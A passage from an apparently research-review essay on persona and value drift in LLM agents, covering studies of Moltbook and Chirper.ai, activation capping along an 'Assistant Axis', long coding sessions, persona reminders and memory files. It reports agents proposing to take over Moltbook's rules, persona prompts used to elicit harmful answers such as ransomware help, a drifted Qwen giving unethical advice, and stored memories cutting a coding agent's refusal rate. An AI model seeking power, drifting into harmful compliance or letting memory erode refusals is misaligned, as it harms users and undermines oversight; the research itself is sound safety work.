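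In Ning Li's data, posts that followed Moltbook's own suggestions, such as sharing something the agent had helped its human with that day, averaged 38.2 upvotes, compared with 7.7 for other posts. They made up 2.5% of posts, and a few very high scores can greatly raise averages like these. If the difference is real, agents were rewarding each other for following the site's suggestions.

Only one of these analyses concerns anything close to values. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* used a Gemini model to judge the 1,000 most upvoted posts and flagged 93 as attempts to gain power on the site, such as proposals that agents take over its rules. The flagged posts had about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others. But every post in the sample was already very popular, so the comparison doesn't show that power seeking earns an ordinary post more upvotes. One agent, Senator_Tommy,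 wrote 23% of the flagged posts. PropensityLabs saw no sign that agents exposed to such posts began to imitate them. The posts also don't show whether any agent acted on what it proposed in public.

### Selection without change in any agent

Votes can still change what people see on a network where every agent stays the same. Suppose 500 agents always write posts with a clickbait score of 20 and another 500 always write posts that score 60, for an average of 40. After a month, 50 of the low-scoring agents and 200 of the high-scoring ones are still posting, so the average has risen to 52. If the site also shows each high-scoring post three times as often as a low-scoring one because it gets more votes, the posts readers see have an average score of 57.

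Moltbook was well suited to this kind of change because its population turned over quickly. *The Lobster Tank* found that 64.5% of agents posted on only one day and that just four posted across the whole 23 days. After 5 February, the average post was 37% longer and received 6.5 upvotes instead of 2.5. The paper attributes both changes to spammers leaving while serious writers stayed. Its data miss most of the site's comments, so its account of falling activity is doubtful, but other records confirm the turnover. In the 40-day dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had gone silent more than two days before the end. Ning Li found that 75.4% of the agents first classed as autonomous did not post in the later part of the study.

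Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed the site for much longer. They used 3.1 million posts from the 100 days up to 6 May and studied 42 communities in detail. Posts grew clearly more alike in 12 of these communities and clearly more varied in eight. Nearly all pairs of communities diverged in vocabulary. A reader would have seen distinct local styles develop, much as they do among people.

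When analyzed separately, long-standing agents had not become more alike. The communities had changed because of which agents joined and left. Newcomers' first posts were already closer to the community they joined than to another chosen at random, and agents whose posts were typical of their community stayed active longer.

Posts more typical of their community also received more votes, but the effect was small. An increase of 0.2 in a post's similarity to its community was associated with a score about 6% higher, with one added to every score so that posts with no votes could be included. This would make typical posts slightly more visible but give an individual agent very little to learn from.

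Some of this evidence for selection is weaker than it looks. An agent usually reads a community's posts before writing its first one, so it could have adapted in that session and still appear to have arrived with the right style. The measure of what is typical also includes the author's own other posts, so an agent that posts constantly and repeats itself will seem to conform because its own posts largely determine what counts as typical. And a newcomer that writes about trading in a trading community has chosen a suitable topic, which reveals little about its persona.

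Li, Han and colleagues assume that agents on Moltbook lack a lasting memory of their own, but a standard OpenClaw agent has one. Their result for established agents doesn't depend on that assumption, and it agrees with the earlier finding of inertia over a period eight times as long. The result is an average over topics and wording, and it excludes agents that people had abandoned or rewritten.

A few very active agents can also make a change look widespread. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied Moltbook from 19 April to 3 May, when the most active tenth of 3,479 authors wrote 78.1% of the posts. They looked for posts that made strong claims about AI agents as a group, such as claims about their rights or threats to them. News about law and regulation seemed to prompt such claims, but one author made 46% of them. Across all kinds of news, only 26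 of 227 authors made any strong claim, and two of them made 44% of these claims. Anyone measuring the average post would have concluded that agents in general were becoming more concerned with their standing.

These records also span changes to the site. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026, according to *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which stores the data by day so researchers can compare the periods before and after. Researchers would have to follow the same agents through both periods, and report separately on those that arrived or left, to distinguish changes in individual agents from changes in the mix of agents on the site.

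*How Agents Represent Humans* (2026) tests whether communities favour agents that already take part in them. For each post, it counts only what the agent did beforehand. If it also counted later activity, an agent that posted more because of a popular post would look as if its participation had earned that post its votes.

### A year on Chirper.ai

The best evidence that agents on a network do influence each other comes from Chirper.ai, a site similar to X that opened in April 2023, where every account is a language model. A person writes a short backstory for an agent, and the site then runs the agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Each agent had a memory of its past posts and actions.

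On average, agents' posts became less like their backstories over time. Pairs of agents in which one followed the other also became more alike, and after a year their similarity was about six times its initial level. Similarity also grew among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so fading personas can't fully explain it.

Hashemi and Macy found that an agent was 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as chance would predict. Because connected agents tended to be alike from the start, Hashemi and Macy tracked how their similarity changed with the length of the connection. This accounts for the initial resemblance but doesn't rule out other causes of the later increase in similarity.

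Agents' posts may also change because the site changes its software. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) describes Chirper as gradually refining each account's characteristics, so posts could move away from the original backstory because the site had updated the persona. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the agents ran on a pool of different models. If the site replaced an older model with a newer one for everybody, all agents might start to write more alike, whether or not they followed each other.

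Survival could also contribute, since a connection can last a year only if both agents stay active. Comparing connected pairs with unconnected pairs of the same age, running on the same models, would help with both problems. If only the connected pairs grew more alike, influence between agents would be the more likely explanation.

The difference from Moltbook is still plausible. Chirper's agents had a record of what they had written, could search for trending posts, and had months for small effects to add up, whereas most agents on Moltbook disappeared within days. However, Hashemi and Macy's comparison of followers concerns exposure to other agents' writing and doesn't test whether likes mattered. It therefore fits the experiments in which models copied the text in front of them but largely ignored its score.

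## Laboratory measurements of drift in long conversations

On Moltbook and Chirper, an agent's model, instructions and feed could all change in the same week. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the model fixed, run a conversation for a set number of turns, and compare the end with the beginning. Hardly any of these experiments include an audience, which is partly why they are useful. An operator who thinks votes changed an agent needs to know how much it would have changed without them.

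### Fading attention to the persona

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test in which pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talked to each other. Popular models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from their personas within eight rounds of conversation.

Li and colleagues attributed this drift partly to attention decay. When a model writes a word, its attention mechanism divides a fixed amount of weight among all the earlier words. The persona instructions stay at the top of the context, but their share of the weight tends to shrink as the conversation grows. They proposed a remedy, split-softmax, that guarantees the instructions a minimum share. It requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an operator who rents a model from Google or Anthropic can't use it.

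In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) gave models 13 psychological questionnaires and one about friendship after 12, 24 and 36 topics of conversation. Larger models changed more than smaller ones, and assigning a persona did not clearly reduce the drift.

LLaMA2 dates from 2023, so eight rounds is a poor guide to how quickly a current model would drift. But *Persistent Personas?* (2026) tested seven newer models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds and found that personas still faded, especially when the model also had a task to complete.

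### Finding a persona inside a model

Most studies judge a persona from what the model writes. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Unlike weights, activations are different for every input. The method has five steps:

1. Make a list of 275 roles, such as editor, consultant, jester and ghost, with five different instructions for playing each one.
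2. Ask the model the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gives 1,200 answers per role. Ask them again with no role assigned.
3. Discard the answers in which the model did not take on the role, as judged by another model.
4. Average the activations over the remaining answers for each role, and over the answers with no role.
5. Subtract the average for all the roles from the average for the answers with no role.

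The result is a direction from the other characters towards the model's usual helpful persona, which Lu and colleagues call the Assistant. A reply's position along this direction shows how Assistant-like the model's activations were as it wrote the reply.

The researchers did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the largest difference among the roles ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and analysts, which closely matches the axis. Pushing a model's activations along the axis also changed its behaviour. When Qwen was instructed to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen. After a push away from the Assistant, it gave its name as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

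### Which conversations move a model

Lu and colleagues then tracked the three models through conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Other language models played the users, and the tested models received no persona instructions. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and those about AI consciousness, whichever model played the user.

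Models moved furthest from the Assistant when users pressed them to reflect on their own processes, asked what their experience was like, revealed emotional distress or requested a particular authorial voice. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them near the Assistant.

The embedding of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the message it has just received and much less on its previous position. In the recursion described earlier, the pull k would be close to 1, and the level it pulls towards would change with each message.

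That conclusion may be a little too strong. A message's embedding also reflects whether the conversation is about code or grief, so some of the accuracy could come from telling the four kinds of conversation apart. In addition, the users' messages became more intense as the conversations went on, partly in response to the model.

In one of the study's examples, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and the model moved far from the Assistant persona and gave unethical advice. Ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, gradually brought it back. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical requests.

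The content of the feed is therefore a likely cause of change in an agent like Tern. Agents on Moltbook often discussed consciousness and whether they persist between sessions, which are close to the topics that caused the most drift in the models.

### Limiting the movement

A model's distance from the Assistant end of the axis is only loosely related to bad conduct. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, asked an unrelated question, and then made a harmful request, such as for help with a ransomware attack. The correlation between a model's position on the axis and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended on the character being played. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models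 playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping, which sets a floor for the model's position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer (a stage of calculation), v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it, and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 10 and v has length 1. The formula leaves a position of 12 unchanged, but raises a position of 6 to 10 by adding 4v to h. Everything in the activations unrelated to the axis stays the same.

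The researchers set the floor near the average position of ordinary Assistant answers and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by assigning the model a persona. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

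The 60% figure may be somewhat too high, because Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of floor and layers and picked the best using these same tests. The figure also applies to deliberate attacks, while the evidence for gradual drift is a few replayed conversations. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen wrote, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it gave more measured answers to the same messages and did not encourage the delusion.

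Operators of posting agents can rarely use capping, because it requires access to activations. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* page describes a public demonstration that shows a model's position on the axis during a chat, with and without capping. But the position measures only how far a model is from its default persona. An agent whose persona file describes a sarcastic poet might be far from the Assistant in its first post, and a move towards the Assistant would then mean it was losing its persona.

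### Long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* studies conditions closer to those of an OpenClaw agent, whose context holds tool results and files as well as conversation. Twenty-nine people donated 57 real sessions with coding agents, the longest with 2,484 user messages. To avoid disturbing a session, the researchers copied it at a chosen point, asked the copy a question and then discarded the copy.

A typical question was which programming language the model liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after hours of debugging it might say "Python" and explain why. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, the researchers asked the same question after meaningless filler text that matched the real session in length and number of turns. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the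 real session.

In the main experiment, 23 models from 10 organisations continued the same session of 1,242 turns, with measurements at 12 points. Seventeen had a gap of at least 0.30. The gap was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1, so a model's maker was a poor predictor of how much it drifted. Among models added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and close to zero for GPT-6.

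Across the 57 sessions, the drift was already present at the first measurement, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly instead of building up. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect. Real work in the context therefore seems to be enough to shift a model's manner, whatever the session's history. This may also explain why compaction failed to remove the drift, since a summary of real work still describes real work. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the gap was −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that the researchers had chosen in advance to count as no effect.

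All 23 models in the main experiment continued a transcript from a Claude agent, so most of them read another model's words as their own earlier replies. Some of the drift may have been imitation of Claude's style. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of how a model changes through its own work, but it is more relevant to agents that spend their sessions reading other agents' posts.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap across the 57 sessions was only 0.165 according to the main judge. Scores from five judges from different model families differed even on whether the average gap was positive, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The five judges' scores did consistently show more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

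A test without a judge, which asked for a single computer command with no introduction or formatting, also found a change. After the real session, Anthropic's models broke this rule more often than they did after filler, and several models from other companies wrote much longer answers. Answers to direct questions about identity showed almost no drift. The models had become less concise and more willing to express preferences, but they had not started claiming to be something else.

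### The effect of restating the persona

*ContextEcho* also tested a remedy called an anchor, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once before the question. It reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and shows a correctly formatted answer. With the anchor, nearly all the models scored close to the maximum, and the effect did not fade in the periods tested.

This result is weaker than it looks. The reminder includes the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", and many of the questions asked about preferences, so the anchor more or less supplied the answers that the judge rewarded. Models that had hardly drifted also scored higher with it. On other formatting tasks, an exchange with the same structure but nothing about persona worked just as well. The anchor seems to make a model more obedient in general. That may be useful to an operator, but it does not show that the anchor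 restores a lost persona.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played a student with moderate or severe ADHD who was telling a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, and four judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54 after every four messages. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the student's ADHD was barely visible.

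Some conversations received reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when the score had moved by about 4.3 points from its first value. A reminder was either the whole persona description or two sentences telling the model to remember it. In the last group, a separate model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a new instruction about them.

| Reminder | First score | Last score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
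|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the whole persona worked somewhat better than the two-sentence reminder, which had no clear effect on the student with moderate ADHD. Sending reminders only after a measured change had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. The persona had already faded by the time the score moved far enough to trigger a reminder, and the score moved that far so often that triggered reminders were at least as frequent as scheduled ones.

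The specific instructions were clearly the most effective, though the 87% figure covers only the decline after the eighth message, when reminders could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the average score fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions, about 61% less than the 19.9-point fall without reminders. The model that wrote the instructions also received ratings for the same 18 symptoms that made up the final score, so its instructions could target exactly what the judges would score. The character as a whole may therefore have improved less than its score.

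Some of the decline may not have been drift. The judges saw only the latest four messages, and a student who has moved on from lectures and homework to another topic will probably show fewer symptoms. Leins and colleagues had no conversations with real students from which to estimate how much decline to expect.

Each reminder was in the model's context for only one reply, and its effect seems to have been brief. On the fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between ratings when there had been no reminder, but changed by less than 1 point when there had been one. The 5-point figure includes the steep fall at the start, so the true difference is probably smaller. Still, the results suggest that an operator should repeat reminders regularly rather than rely on one.

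Tern's operator could do this by adding a line to the message that starts each heartbeat, such as "Check each reading against the second sensor before you post it." Leins and colleagues' results suggest that this line would work better than "Remember your persona", and the operator could send it without measuring drift first.

### When questionnaires and conduct disagree

A researcher can ask a model about its persona or watch what it does, and the two methods often give different results. *Best Friends, Not Forever* (Venkit, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) compared them for AI companions, whose users expect the same character to come back each time. Its test, ANCHOR (unrelated to the anchor in *ContextEcho*), consisted of 2,008 artificial conversations covering 27 personas, four models, nine interaction schedules and three kinds of generated memory.

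The models answered a 102-item questionnaire about the persona, and judges rated individual replies. According to the questionnaire, how well a persona lasted varied by model and by the part of the persona the items covered. The questionnaire results disagreed with the ratings of the replies, and results also varied with the evaluator. An operator who used only the questionnaire could therefore have concluded that a persona was intact when its replies were out of character, or the reverse.

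ANCHOR also tested whether a companion could recall how its relationship with the user had developed. The models answered 44.4% of these questions correctly on average. On questions about the user's state, they did little better than guessing among four options. No form of context or memory consistently solved either problem. A companion can keep its manner while forgetting its history with the user, so Venkit and colleagues recommend reporting the two separately.

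*Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) found a similar gap after simulated life events. 100 personas took a standard personality questionnaire and made decisions in described situations, before and after 11 events. Changes in their questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to changes in their decisions. Correlations ranged from 0.003 to 0.105 across eight models, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Questionnaire scores can also change because of how the test is given. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* tested 25 open models and found that reordering the questions could shift the results considerably. Including the conversation history sometimes made the answers more variable. An operator who wants to compare an agent's personality test scores from months apart should therefore first give the test several times in one day, with the questions reordered, to see how much the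 scores vary without any drift.

The mismatch can also occur when a model adopts a persona. In *Personascope*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues score how fully a model speaks as a character and, separately, how much its behaviour changes. They found that a model can adopt the voice completely without behaving any differently.

### Values that were wrong from the start

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, studied expressed values directly. They built 1,238 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. Each persona had a position on two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values.

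Each persona had about six conversations, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept summaries of earlier ones. A judge model estimated each persona's values from what it wrote. A persona counted as faithful if its first two conversations clearly matched its assigned values, and as drifting if its position over its whole history differed from its position in those two.

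| Model | Faithful at the start | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Most personas thus did not express their assigned values even at the start, and few changed afterwards. The error had a consistent direction. Among Gemini's personas, 10.3% were assigned values on the traditional and survival sides, but 37.2% were rated there at the end. Only 3.9% drifted, so most of this increase must have been present in the first conversations. Personas with moderate positions on both dimensions became less common with all three models.

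The drift figures are probably somewhat low. The whole history includes the first two conversations, about a third of the total, so it could easily hide a change in the last one or two. Some personas may also have seemed stable because the model was expressing its own usual opinions throughout. A single judge model produced the ratings, and Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate. Even so, the difference between the two columns is too large for these problems to explain easily.

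Two findings are relevant to writing persona files. Personas instructed to be persuasive had about three to five times the odds of failing to express their assigned values. When the researchers removed biographical details such as age, religion and occupation, the share of faithful personas rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini. The second result is less certain because it comes from 82 personas spread evenly over all combinations of values. The full group had a higher proportion of moderate personas, which were hardest for the models to play, so the smaller group would probably have done better even with the details left in.

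An operator could easily mistake an initial failure for drift. Suppose Tern's persona file calls for caution, but Tern has made confident claims since its first day. If the operator notices only after a popular post in the third week, the votes will look like the cause. A few test questions before the first public post would have revealed the problem.

### From one partner to a public feed

These experiments mostly had one partner and one conversation, whereas a posting agent may read posts from 25 strangers in a single session. In *SPASM*, Luo and Laban describe "echoing", in which one model gradually mirrors its partner. The influences of 25 strangers might largely cancel out if their posts vary, but would push the agent in the same direction if most of the posts share a style. No experiment here shows how strong that push would be.

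The direction of change depends on the character an agent starts with. The simulated student lost an unusual character and became more ordinary, while the models in Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations started as ordinary assistants and moved away from that character. Tern's dry tone might fade into generic helpfulness over a long coding task, or become more dramatic after an afternoon of posts about machine consciousness.

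None of the models saw votes or follower counts, so any effect of approval would add to the changes measured here. In *ContextEcho*, ordinary work changed a model's manner almost at once, so an operator who compares a working agent with the same model in an empty chat will find a difference on the first day. The baseline for drift should be the agent with its usual files, tools and feed already in its context.

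Laboratory findings about values are the hardest to apply to long-running agents. Most of the measures cover tone, self-description or stated opinions, and Lu and colleagues' harmful requests come closest to testing what a model will do. But helping with ransomware is an extreme case, and a model could refuse it every time while becoming careless about smaller things. For Tern, a better experiment would compare how often it checked a troublesome second sensor before and after a long conversation.

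## Experiments on persona files and memory

An agent's persona file and notes carry over between sessions, even when its conversation does not. Researchers can test how much these files matter by changing one, keeping the rest of the setup the same, and comparing what the agent writes or does. Most such experiments are small, and they show more about how stored text affects an agent than about how readers' reactions get into that text.

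### Thirteen configurations on Moltbook

Wilson and colleagues ran their thirteen OpenClaw agents on the live site for a week. Four agents had different persona files, four had different models, and four had different operating rules. The thirteenth was a control with OpenClaw's default files. All but the four with different models ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The persona file made by far the largest difference to how much an agent wrote.

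| Agent | What its persona file asks for | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | One precise sentence, never a question | 9.30 | 0 |
| Mirror | The tone and wording of whoever it is talking to | 84.25 | 4.8 |
| Control | Opinions, and brevity when possible | 91.93 | 7.8 |
| Contrarian | The view that nobody else has voiced | 122.10 | 23.4 |
| Explainer | Complete answers with headings or numbered steps | 261.47 | 6.2 |

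The four agents with different models averaged between 96 and 216 words, and those with different operating rules between 66 and 93.

These persona files more or less specify length, so the result mainly shows that agents followed style instructions for a week while exposed to strangers' posts. The message that started each session also helped by reminding them of their persona file.

There was only one agent per condition. That hardly matters for a difference as large as 9 words against 261, but it matters for the smaller ones. Among the agents with different operating rules, two could act freely and two had orders to be cautious. In each pair, one agent kept notes and the other had its files wiped every session. The number of Moltbook communities they took part in was:

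| | Kept notes | Files wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Free to act | 8 | 5 |
| Told to be cautious | 4 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory explores more because it does not become attached to particular communities. The cautious pair fits this explanation, but among the agents that were free to act, the one without notes visited fewer communities. Chance could easily explain both differences. Wiping the files also may not have removed the agents' memory, because OpenClaw kept one continuing conversation for each agent.

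The study can't show drift, because every figure is an average over the whole week. An agent that began with 300-word comments and ended with 220-word ones would look the same as one that wrote 260 words throughout. The researchers stored the time of each post, so someone could still compare the first two days with the last two. The persona files were read-only. Wilson and colleagues propose two follow-up studies, one that changes the files partway through and one that lets agents edit SOUL.md.

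### Exchanging personas and memories

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) compares persona and memory more directly. The researchers put 50 agents on simulated social platforms, including a public feed with likes, comments and followers. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point. At set times, they copied the agents and tested the copies separately so that the tests could not affect the simulation.

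They then gave a copy of one agent the persona prompt or the accumulated memory of another. Across 20 pairs, either change moved the recipient's behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's, and memory moved it slightly further than the prompt. The two effects add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap, probably because the donor's notes reflect the donor's persona. An operator who gives an agent a new persona file but keeps its old notes should therefore expect a mixture of the two characters.

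When the researchers gave an agent another agent's accumulated state and restarted it inside a running world, it behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

Alisch and colleagues also used the model's activations to measure which traits and emotions the agents expressed as they wrote. An agent's personality accounted for its average level on 199 of 241 traits but on only 2 of 11 emotions. In this experiment, the persona prompt had much more effect on an agent's character than on its emotional tone, which presumably depended more on what was happening around it. Most of the results come from one model, Qwen3.5-122B. Each world ran for about 70 hours, so the results can't show what happens over months.

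### Restoring the persona file but keeping the notes

Operators who dislike how an agent has changed will probably start by restoring its old persona file. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam argues that this may come too late, because the change has already spread to other parts of the agent. The paper's five layers are:

1. Pretraining, which gives the model its general knowledge and abilities.
2. Post-training alignment, which shapes its default behaviour and what it refuses.
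3. Self-narrative, meaning the persona file and similar descriptions.
4. Memory.
5. Weight-level adaptation, meaning later changes to the model's weights that result from the agent's own activity.

Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern:

g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, c is how strongly it affects later behaviour, r is how easily someone can reverse a change, and o is how easily someone can observe it. Each runs from 0 to 1. For memory, the score is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or 0.61. For the persona file it is only 0.02, because an operator can see every edit and undo nearly all of them. The inputs are illustrative guesses, so the formula helps explain the argument but doesn't prove it.

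The paper's first experiment tested the argument on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description specified careful, thorough advice that was open about uncertainty, and an edited one specified short, decisive advice with few caveats. While the edited version was in place, the model received five messages from a user who wanted quick answers and wrote in one of them that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness". The agent's software selected which of these exchanges to store. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the stored notes.

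In each condition, the model gave advice on five difficult decisions, such as whether to install an urgent security patch that might break a large customer's system. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the advice from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no notes | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no notes | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
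| Edited description, with notes | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, notes kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The share of the change in style that survived is the remaining difference divided by the full difference:

(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two thirds of the change therefore outlasted the edit to the persona file. The same calculation for thoroughness gives 94%.

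The experiment used only five tasks and one model family, with a model as the judge. The judge also saw the current self-description alongside each answer, which may have influenced its scores. A bigger problem is that the experiment lacked a condition in which the model kept its original description throughout and received the same five messages. The notes recorded a user's explicit wish for speed, and a careful adviser might well follow that wish even if nobody had edited its persona. If such an adviser also scored 5.4, the edit itself would have had no lasting effect.

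An operator would see much the same result, because the agent would still give hasty advice after the rollback. If Tern's notes include "Records get votes, so publish them quickly", restoring the line about checking every reading leaves it with conflicting instructions.

A second experiment in the paper used embeddings instead of a judge to measure how far the answers of GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 moved from their original ones on ten tasks. After the original description was restored, the answers were still about 80% as far away as they had been under the edited one. But the "memory" in this experiment was a fixed list of 50 technical questions and answers, unrelated to the persona or the tasks. The edited description could not have left any trace in that list, so the remaining distance can't be a leftover from the edit. Adding 50 short answers to the context was probably enough to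 change the models' replies. Tallam acknowledges that the experiment can't separate lasting effects of memory from general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger one with a condition that also clears the notes.

### When the persona file stops loading

An agent can also lose its persona when its persona file does not change. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called Paul, running on Claude Opus 4.5, responded to an ordinary greeting on Discord as if Paul were someone else. It also denied that it could reach the user there. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, using the agent's saved files and conversations.

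The failure occurred because the software put the persona into the system prompt when a conversation started but left it out whenever the conversation resumed. In a logged example, the prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 on the second turn, although the conversation history was intact. The heartbeat had seemed the likely cause, since a long series of automatic checks might have gradually pushed the persona aside, but the failure never occurred in 46 tests with the persona loaded on every turn, including a replay of the original conversation.

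Fraile Navarro then loaded the persona either on every turn or only at the start, and gave each conversation 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats before a message from a human. None of the 20 conversations with the persona on every turn failed, but 37 of the 40 with it only at the start did. In those failures, the agent treated Paul as another party, did not recognise that the user was writing to it, or answered with the standard heartbeat acknowledgement. All ten start-only conversations with a single heartbeat failed, and adding more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate. Unlike slow drift, this change was abrupt and had a technical cause.

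Conversation alone could sometimes maintain the persona. In 20 tests without the persona in its prompt, the agent never treated Paul as someone else when it had a human exchange rich in details about him instead of a heartbeat. Putting the persona back into the prompt also prevented this mistake in all 20 tests of that remedy.

A user could easily have missed the problem. In the original incident, the agent seemed to recover after the user contradicted it. The same correction restored normal conversation in 13 of 37 failed sessions. In a further test, the researchers asked apparently recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the rest answered as Claude. All 17 agents whose persona had stayed loaded answered as Paul. These counts use a coding scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after coders disagreed about answers that mentioned both names, but the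 original scheme gave similar counts of 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

The study covers one model and one software setup, and it compressed the heartbeats into a short time. It measured which identity the agent claimed but did not measure whether its values had changed. OpenClaw now reloads the persona on every turn by default, but the old behaviour is still an option. An operator who hit this fault in the same week as a popular post might well have blamed the audience. Comparing versions of SOUL.md would not have revealed the fault, because the file had not changed.

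### Notes that change what an agent does

The experiments so far mostly measured style and self-description. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested actions instead. They stored notes about a user's personality, such as being thrifty, impatient or willing to take risks, and then gave agents tasks where those preferences did not apply. They looked at the parameters, or settings, that the agents chose when using tools.

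With these notes in memory, the agents chose worse settings at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. All eight models showed the effect, and neither warnings in the prompt nor filters for irrelevant memories fully prevented it. Dabas and colleagues had repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios to stress the agents, so the rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, a note meant to affect only Tern's tone could also affect its conduct. If Tern records that its readers are impatient, it may write shorter posts, but it may also request fewer sensor readings.

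Stored experience can also weaken refusals. In an experiment reported in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B received strategies drawn from its own earlier work and then faced harmful instructions. Its refusal rate fell by 45%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Because the model's weights did not change, this is fairly strong evidence that memory alone can alter something close to an agent's values. However, the memory held lessons from coding tasks and nothing from an audience.

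*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves interactions that received good ratings and later retrieves the ones most similar to its current situation as a guide. A posting agent with this design would reread its most popular posts before writing a new one. Earlier experiments found that models tend to copy the attempts they are shown and largely ignore the scores. Feedback would matter more under this design because votes would determine which posts the agent saw, so it could drift towards what readers like even if it ignored every score. To avoid this, an operator could have the agent save a random selection of its posts, or none.

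### Agents that rewrite their own boundaries

*MicroVerse* let agents edit a description of themselves and recorded the edits. Claude Haiku 4.5 played all 25 characters, who ranged from helpful to ruthless and competed for water in a simulated desert. Each character had a fixed original profile and a current profile that it could revise, and it saw both on every turn. After recording enough important memories, a character was told to reflect on them and to revise its profile only if the memories had genuinely changed the character.

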